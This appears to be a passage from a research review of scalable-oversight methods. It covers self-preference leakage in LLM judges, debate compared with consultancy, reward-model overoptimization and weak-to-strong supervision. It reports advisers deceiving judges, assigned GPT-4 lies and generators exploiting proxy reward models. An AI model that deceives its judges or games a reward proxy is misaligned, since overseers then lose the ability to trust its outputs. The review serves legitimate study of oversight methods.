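Leakage did not appear in every pair. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral 7B as the student and 1.7% with a larger Qwen model. The score also combines the biases of two judges, so it cannot show which is more biased. To help separate the two, Li and colleagues used people's comparisons of 100 sets of responses, and concluded that Gemini favoured its own student most and Llama least.

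The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' responses, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a response would not reveal the problem. A small classifier, however, could identify which of three students had written a response with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test, another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features while keeping their meaning, and leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

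The average leakage score depended heavily on the training method, at 23.6% for students that imitated the generator's responses but only 5.2% for students trained with DPO on its preferences. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 graded both the students that had imitated GPT-4 and the students that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then received GPT-4's feedback. If leakage worked the same way there, it favoured imitation more than feedback, contrary to what Sharma and colleagues expected.

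Leakage could plausibly have produced imitation's lead of roughly six points for Mistral 7B. Subtracting the leakage scores from that lead would not give a valid correction, because Li and colleagues compared students with each other, while Sharma and colleagues compared each student with an older GPT-3 model. The experiments with Claude also can't show whether leakage caused the lead, because Claude again filled all three roles. A fairer check, which would require no new training, would have Claude grade the students trained with GPT-4 and GPT-4 grade those trained with Claude.

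Leakage is less of a threat to the finding that feedback added little when GPT-4 was also the teacher. Both students in that comparison were trained on GPT-4's responses, so any bias GPT-4 had toward such students would apply similarly to both.

### Debate against a single adviser

Debate is a proposed way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, so that the debater with the true answer usually wins. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

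In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and advisers could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were experienced debaters, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers in some sessions. To equalize the amount of text per round, the team let an adviser write twice as much as each debater.

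Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same dataset but had language models do all the arguing. Both people and models acted as judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
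| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% |

Without any help, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time and their model judges 48%. Michael and colleagues' results are less tightly controlled because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but designed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the participants changed over those months. They report partial checks for such differences.

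### Giving the adviser the wrong answer

In both studies, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which people cannot distinguish true answers from false ones and a model learns only to sound right. The even split also made both answers equally likely to be correct at the outset, as in debate. But a judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in consultancy hears it only half the time.

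If the adviser argues for the right answer with probability p, then

**judge's accuracy = p × accuracy with a right adviser + (1 − p) × accuracy with a wrong adviser**

Human advisers with the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if advisers were right and wrong equally often, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. The table applies these rates to advisers who are right more often and adds a judge who always agrees with the adviser.

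| Adviser argues for the right answer | Judge with the 2023 rates | Judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 74% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 70% |
| 90% of the time | 85% | 90% |

At these rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% if advisers were right about 86% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, since judges who knew their adviser was usually right would trust it more, and so accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

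Khan and colleagues found that model judges scored 54% with consultancy, only slightly better than a judge who always agrees with the adviser. With sides assigned equally, that judge would score 50%, as would any judge who accepts the adviser's answer at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. The 22-point advantage of debate therefore comes from a setting in which trusting the adviser is no better than guessing.

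Assigning the adviser the wrong answer does not always lower the baseline. In 2023, with GPT-4 as the adviser, human judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, perhaps because its training had rewarded honesty, and that judges could identify the false answer from its clumsy lies. A sincerely mistaken model would not give them this clue. Assigned lies can therefore be harder or easier to catch than the mistakes a supervisor would meet in practice.

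### Advisers who choose their side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open consultancy, in which an adviser argues for the answer it believes, with open debate, in which a second debater must argue against the answer the first one believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the adviser and both debaters, and four language models of different strengths judged the arguments on nine tasks.

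Debate beat consultancy across the tasks when sides were assigned. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini could choose which answer to argue for, it picked the right one for 88% of questions that came with an article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. Under this condition, consultancy did better than debate on the questions with articles. On the other questions, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy did better with weaker judges.

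But the judges in open consultancy were about as convinced by a wrong adviser as by a right one. In open debate they accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Invented acceptance rates show why overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the model's chosen answer is right 88% of the time under both methods.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 84% |
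| Wrong answers accepted | 90% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 88% | 92% |

The judge in consultancy doesn't improve accuracy here, because the accepted answers are right exactly as often as the adviser is. Debate removes some of the mistakes. This difference matters if developers use the judge's decisions as training rewards, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them. Assigned consultancy makes the baseline look too weak for ordinary use, but the overall accuracy of open consultancy can make it look better than it is for training.

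Kenton and colleagues built the open versions by reusing sessions in which the assigned side happened to match the answer Gemini gave when asked directly, instead of running new ones. This saved computation, but the adviser in those sessions was still arguing for an assigned side. Judges were less accurate when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer than when the adviser had been assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemini chose wrongly mainly on harder questions. If so, the 85% estimated above for advisers who are right 90% of the time is probably too high.

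*Confirmation bias* (2025) addresses the baseline problem by comparing people who receive open consultancy alone with people who also receive an intervention. Both groups get an adviser that chooses its own side, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the intervention. The paper also describes a 2025 critique of assigned consultancy as a benchmark, which proposes measuring how strongly a method rewards truth-telling over deception.

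*Confirmation bias* also describes earlier experiments in which "double consultancy" was the strongest baseline. In double consultancy, the judge hears a separate adviser for each answer, but the advisers do not reply to each other. The right answer always has an advocate, as in debate, so any advantage for debate must come from the exchange. Comparing debate with double consultancy is therefore a better test of whether rebuttal helps than comparing it with a single adviser.

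The choice of sides still limits what the main debate results show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes them as finding that judges are less accurate under consultancy when the adviser has the wrong answer half the time. It also points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. The error rate will vary with the model and the task, so comparisons would be more useful if they reported results for right and wrong advisers separately. Readers could then apply the error rate they expect.

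### Persuasion and length

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and then pick the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did, because the advisers improved most when arguing for the wrong answer. Applying the same selection to debate and advice therefore treated them equally but widened the gap between them. The choice is reasonable for studying what would happen if developers trained models to persuade, but it gives a poor estimate of how debate compares with advice from an ordinary assistant.

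The number of rounds had a similar effect. Khan and colleagues gave both methods three rounds in their main experiments. In tests with up to six rounds, extra rounds made model judges more accurate in consultancy but not in debate, where some judges did best after one or two. The gap would probably have been smaller if each method had used its best number of rounds, although this would also have allowed advisers more text.

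The studies also handled length differently. Khan and colleagues allowed advisers 300 words per turn and debaters 150, so both methods could produce up to 900 words of argument. Kenton and colleagues limited everyone to 150 words per turn, so over three rounds their judges could read up to 900 words in a debate but only 450 from an adviser. The difference may not have mattered much, since cutting both methods from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

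### Which questions reached the judges

Debate studies also select their questions, and the selection can favour debate. Michael and colleagues used only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, and that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. Khan and colleagues likewise used only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and found unambiguous. In both studies, the wrong option was the one readers had rated the best distractor.

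These rules make sense for an experiment that needs a reliable answer key. They also ensure that the story contains evidence for the right answer, which an honest debater can quote. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave that evidence out. The most common problem in human consultancy was that judges failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52% of the sessions they got wrong. A convincing distractor also makes the wrong answer easier to defend. Khan and colleagues chose the best distractor partly because models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer.

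Questions without a clear answer may be harder to settle by debate. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 errors by their strongest judge in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit the wrong answer. The filters used for the story questions would tend to remove such ambiguous questions.

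Khan and colleagues' human results also rest on few questions. Their final test collected 953 judgments on only 47 questions. More judgments on the same questions give a better estimate of how people judge them, but little evidence about whether the result would hold for other questions.

Kenton and colleagues covered a wider range, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. For most multiple-choice datasets, they paired the right answer with a random wrong one, which is usually easier to reject than the most plausible wrong answer. In one task that included articles, each article was an expert's explanation of the right answer, so an honest debater had ideal evidence to quote.

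Verified quotations may account for much of debate's success on such tasks. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat assigned consultancy on the tasks without articles, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate.

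## Whether results from stand-in labellers hold for people

A labelling model can get many labels wrong and still lead researchers to the right winner, because only unequal bias changes the gap between two methods. If method A would beat method B by g points with human labels, and using a model instead costs each method some points, A still wins if

**A's loss − B's loss < g**

The table starts from a true lead of three points.

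| Labeller | A's score | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 65 | A leads by 3 |
| Model that costs each method 10 points | 58 | 55 | A leads by 3 |
| Model that costs A 6 points and B 4 | 62 | 61 | A leads by 1 |
| Model that costs A 6 points and B 1 | 62 | 64 | B leads by 2 |

The model that reverses the result lowers the two methods' scores by 7 points in total, less than either of the other models does. So a labeller's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will rank two methods correctly.

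Readers of a stand-in experiment see one method's measured lead, but not how much of it comes from the labelling model favouring that method. If the measured lead is three points, the method would still lead with human labels only if the labelling model favoured it by less than three. Researchers could measure this directly only by running both methods with human labels too, which is the expense they were trying to avoid, so most have settled for cheaper checks.

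### A reward model in place of people

Human preference data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more comparisons than they could afford to buy, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the labeller. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

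They were studying overoptimization. As a generator is pushed harder towards responses that the proxy scores highly, the gold score first rises and then falls, because the generator starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-N, they found that

**gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)**

where d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the generator's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β.

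Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. That is a demanding test of the curve, but the gold model also graded the responses, so the test can't show that people's judgments would follow the same curve. The labels were also less noisy than human ones, since they always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred.

### The same methods with human feedback

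In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether results from stand-in labellers hold for people. They built a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators, and used it to train models with several methods and grade them. They then trained models on human preferences and had people grade those models. All the models they trained started from LLaMA 7B.

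Across eleven systems, the rankings from the simulator and from people had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. For n systems without ties, the formula is

**correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))**

The published results give win rates for ten systems as judged by both people and stand-in labellers, and the rank correlation between the two sets is also 0.98. The rankings differ by two swaps of neighbouring systems. Four of the ten are models the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, and most of these are easy to rank. Without them, one swap remains among six systems and the correlation is 0.94. Only four of those six learned from preferences, and their order was the same in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

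The gaps between systems' win rates are a better guide to how far to trust a lead found with simulated labellers. All the win rates are against the same older GPT-3 model.

| Comparison | Lead in the simulator | Lead with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO over best-of-1024 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Best-of-1024 over expert iteration (imitating best-of-N picks) | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Expert iteration over imitating 10,000 responses | 5.2 | 1.4 |
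| Imitating 10,000 responses over imitating preferred responses as well | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Imitating 10,000 responses over imitating 52,000 | −2.5 | 3.6 |
| PPO over ChatGPT | −14.6 | 2.2 |

Excluding ChatGPT, the lead changed by about 2 to 6 points when people replaced the simulator. Much of this could be chance, since each change combines four win rates, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Even so, a three-point lead in this simulator would be weak evidence of what people would prefer.

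The ChatGPT comparison changed by almost 17 points. The simulated annotators preferred responses from the model that did the judging. This form of preference leakage may have helped ChatGPT. But people are an imperfect standard too. Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for short responses, and both human and simulated annotators liked long ones. Dubois and colleagues did not believe that their small PPO model was better than ChatGPT.

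The validation would also have missed a good method that the simulator had wrongly rejected. The team did not train two of the methods on human feedback because they had done poorly during development.

### Why the simulator needed noise

The team's first simulated annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Despite this near-human agreement rate, best-of-1024 came out far ahead of PPO when GPT-4 was the labeller, whereas people preferred PPO.

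Training on GPT-4's labels showed no overoptimization, so best-of-1024 sampling looked better than it should have. Dubois and colleagues think this happened because GPT-4 was too consistent. A single human judgment differed from the majority of three 35% of the time, compared with only 10% for GPT-4. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, and picking its top-scoring response out of 1,024 makes it more likely that the chosen response is one it overrated.

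To fix this, the team used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and randomly reversed 25% of the training labels. Overoptimization then appeared, as it had with human data. This made the noisy labels better than GPT-4's for comparing methods, but they were less useful for training. When people judged models trained in simulation, PPO with the noisy annotators had a win rate of 43%, compared with 50% for PPO with GPT-4's labels and 44% for the model that both had started from.

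Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found another comparison that depends on label noise. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter gold model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. They trained five proxies instead of one, and scored each response by the average of the five scores, by the lowest, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With clean labels, none of these rules led to overoptimization in best-of-N. With 25% of the labels reversed, only averaging did, a weakness that an experiment with clean labels would have missed.

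The most recent of these studies is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Its gold model has 70 billion parameters and its proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score that a proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues then added noise that depends on how close two responses are:

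**chance of a wrong label = 1 / (1 + e^(difference in gold score))**

Pairs whose scores differ by 0.2 get the wrong label 45% of the time, compared with 5% for pairs whose scores differ by 3. This method is more realistic than reversing labels regardless of difficulty, and it changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit. For the smallest proxy, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation instead of 99.2%, and a plain logarithm then fitted slightly better than the curve, but not significantly.

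All this noise is random, so it can make a labelling model as erratic as people but can't reproduce their consistent tastes, such as a liking for long responses. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

### Changing the gold model

Researchers can also repeat an evaluation with a different gold model. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compared training on human preferences with training on the preferences of OPT-125M, a very small language model that had learned from human preferences. A gold model scored the trained models' responses, and the models trained on OPT-125M's feedback scored as high as those trained on human feedback, or higher. The winner was the same when the evaluation was repeated with two other gold models.

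With a 1.3-billion-parameter student and five further random splits of the data, the average scores were 4.81 for OPT-125M's feedback and 4.67 for human feedback, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. A difference that small could easily be chance. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it preferred each side about half the time, so it is safer to treat the two kinds of feedback as tied.

Using three gold models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but not against biases they share. Shared biases are a particular concern here because one of the two methods relies on human judgment. If reward models tend to give high scores to something people dislike, all three will underrate human feedback.

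OPT-125M disagreed with the human label on 39.4% of pairs, and the gold model agreed with OPT-125M in 44.3% of those cases. Tao and Li conclude that human labels are often wrong. But the gold model may be unreliable on these pairs too, since many of them are close. When GPT-4 judged a sample of them ten times each, its most common choice made up only 66% of its answers on average, compared with 84% for pairs where OPT-125M agreed with the human label. Asking several more people to judge the disputed pairs would help show which labels were wrong.

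### A weak model in place of people

In gold-model designs, the labeller is usually larger than the models that learn from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed this to study how people might supervise models that are more capable than they are. A small model stands in for people, and a large one for the future system. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to serve as a ceiling. Their main measure is

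**performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)**

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The best training method also depended on the task. On language tasks, it was adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. In chess, it was using a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. For predicting preferences, it was extra training on unlabelled text from the task. We therefore can't safely assume that the best method in one of these settings will be the best in another, let alone with human supervisors.

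Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their design differs from the problem it represents. First, future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they may easily copy human mistakes, whereas today's large models may not be able to imitate a small one easily. Second, the large models were pretrained on a great deal of human work, which may make human-level ability easy to bring out, but no comparable record of superhuman work exists. Both differences would make the results too optimistic. They could also affect the methods unequally, since a method that relies on the student's confidence should suffer most if the student's knowledge is hard to bring out.

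The worry about copying has some support. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had been trained to match its labels. In early experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are easier to imitate than a small model's, the encouraging results may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest using labels from third-grade children in future work, which would at least test real human errors.

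*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the errors that reach the student to the overlap between what the supervisor and student represent. Errors within that overlap hold the student back. A person and a small language model probably overlap with a large model in different ways. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student is also limited when the supervisor is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, or when the student trains too long on the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) argues that the weak-to-strong design needs to be more robust to changes in the data, and proposes adjusting the weight given to each of several supervisors during training.

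Tao and Li dispute the size of the gap. They argue that accuracy on human preference labels is a poor measure because the labels are noisy, and that weak feedback matches human feedback when a trained model's responses are scored instead. A gold model gave those scores, so the dispute is partly about which stand-in to trust.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good its student will be. Their results cover students that learn linearly and are scored by squared error. Such a student picks up only the supervisor errors it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

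Unlabelled data can't show which situation applies. Li and Cai construct two cases in which everything observable is the same, including the supervisors' predictions and the trained students. Training on a supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Without correct labels, any procedure for telling the cases apart is right no more than half the time in at least one of them. The number of correct labels needed can be small, however. When choosing among supervisors, it depends on how many differences between their students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Real language models don't learn linearly, but the result is a good reason to collect at least some human labels in any stand-in experiment.

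### The evidence for the 2023 claim

Lightman and colleagues state that a large reward model can "reliably approximate human supervision" for smaller ones. The most direct test would be to train some small models on human labels and others on the large model's labels for the same solutions, then compare the results. The paper doesn't report such a test, or how often the large model's step labels match human ones.

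The paper directly tests whether the large PRM can choose solutions, which it does well. But a model can rank whole solutions well and still mislabel individual steps, and the small models learned from the step labels. The rest of the case for using the PRM in place of human labellers is an inference from process supervision doing better in both experiments. Only some of the small-scale findings have a counterpart with human labels.

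| Finding with the large PRM as labeller | Evidence with human step labels |
|---|---|
| The PRM beats an ORM trained on final-answer labels | Same winner at large scale, with different solutions for each model |
| The PRM beats an ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels | None |
| Active learning makes labels 2.6 times as efficient | None, since a full-scale test cost too much |
| Retraining the selector brings no gain | The team retrained it during human labelling but did not test the effect |

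The two experiments agree on the first finding, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it holds for people. Two methods can be ranked in only two ways, so even an uninformative stand-in would match people half the time. The clear lead in both experiments makes a coincidence less likely, but the large-scale lead is partly due to active learning. The second finding has no such support, and the large PRM's step errors can also compound in the outcome labels it depends on.

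The large PRM's consistency could also be a problem, because it applies the same standard to every solution while human annotators vary. To join the main phase of labelling, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels on only 75% of the screening questions. In the simulator of Dubois and colleagues, an overly consistent labeller made best-of-1024 look too good, and it could do the same for a small PRM in a best-of-500 test. The large-scale results suggest that this effect was small, because the lead of a PRM trained on human labels kept growing up to 1,860 candidates.

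A team could test the claim with existing labels by setting aside part of PRM800K, training a large PRM on the rest, and having that PRM label the solutions set aside. It would then train small PRMs and ORMs on those solutions, once with the human labels and once with the large PRM's labels. If the gap between PRM and ORM were about the same with both sets of labels, that would directly support the claim. Until then, the evidence supports using the large PRM to determine which method is better in mathematics, but not to measure how much better it is or the exact benefit of active learning.

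### Larger models and tasks without an answer key

Which method does better can also depend on the size of the models. Burns and colleagues found that training with the confidence term did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A team that could train only small students would have rejected the method that works better for large ones.

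Trends also differ between tasks. As students got larger, they recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less in chess. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends across proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, but left out two smaller ones that barely beat chance and did not fit the trends. The evidence for process supervision is better than a single small-scale result, because the same method did best with base models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 200.

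There is less evidence beyond mathematics. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues also did better on the science exams, but those exams had answer keys and covered subjects close to mathematics. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend. In the 14-subject study by Lee and colleagues, the PRM's lead disappeared when a model labelled the steps, and switching to a different labelling model restored about one point of it.

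Tasks without an answer key also lack a safeguard that the small-scale experiment of 2023 had. There, the large PRM supplied the labels but the test was scored against reference answers, so a small model could not raise its score by learning the large PRM's quirks. Without an answer key, a model often has to grade the test as well, which can give misleading results. In the simulator of Dubois and colleagues, the simulated annotators put PPO 10 points above the model it had started from, but people put a PPO model trained on the simulated preferences about a point below that starting model.

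Researchers are training PRMs with imperfect labels outside mathematics. *DC-W2S* (2026) does so for biological reasoning and looks for the most useful examples in noisy data. Better selection may produce better models, but a team would still need some expert labels to check whether its experiment ranks methods the way experts would. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for human preferences on 10,000 instructions and $242 to have people evaluate each model. Biologists' time would cost far more, but a team could limit the check to the two leading methods and a smaller set of problems.
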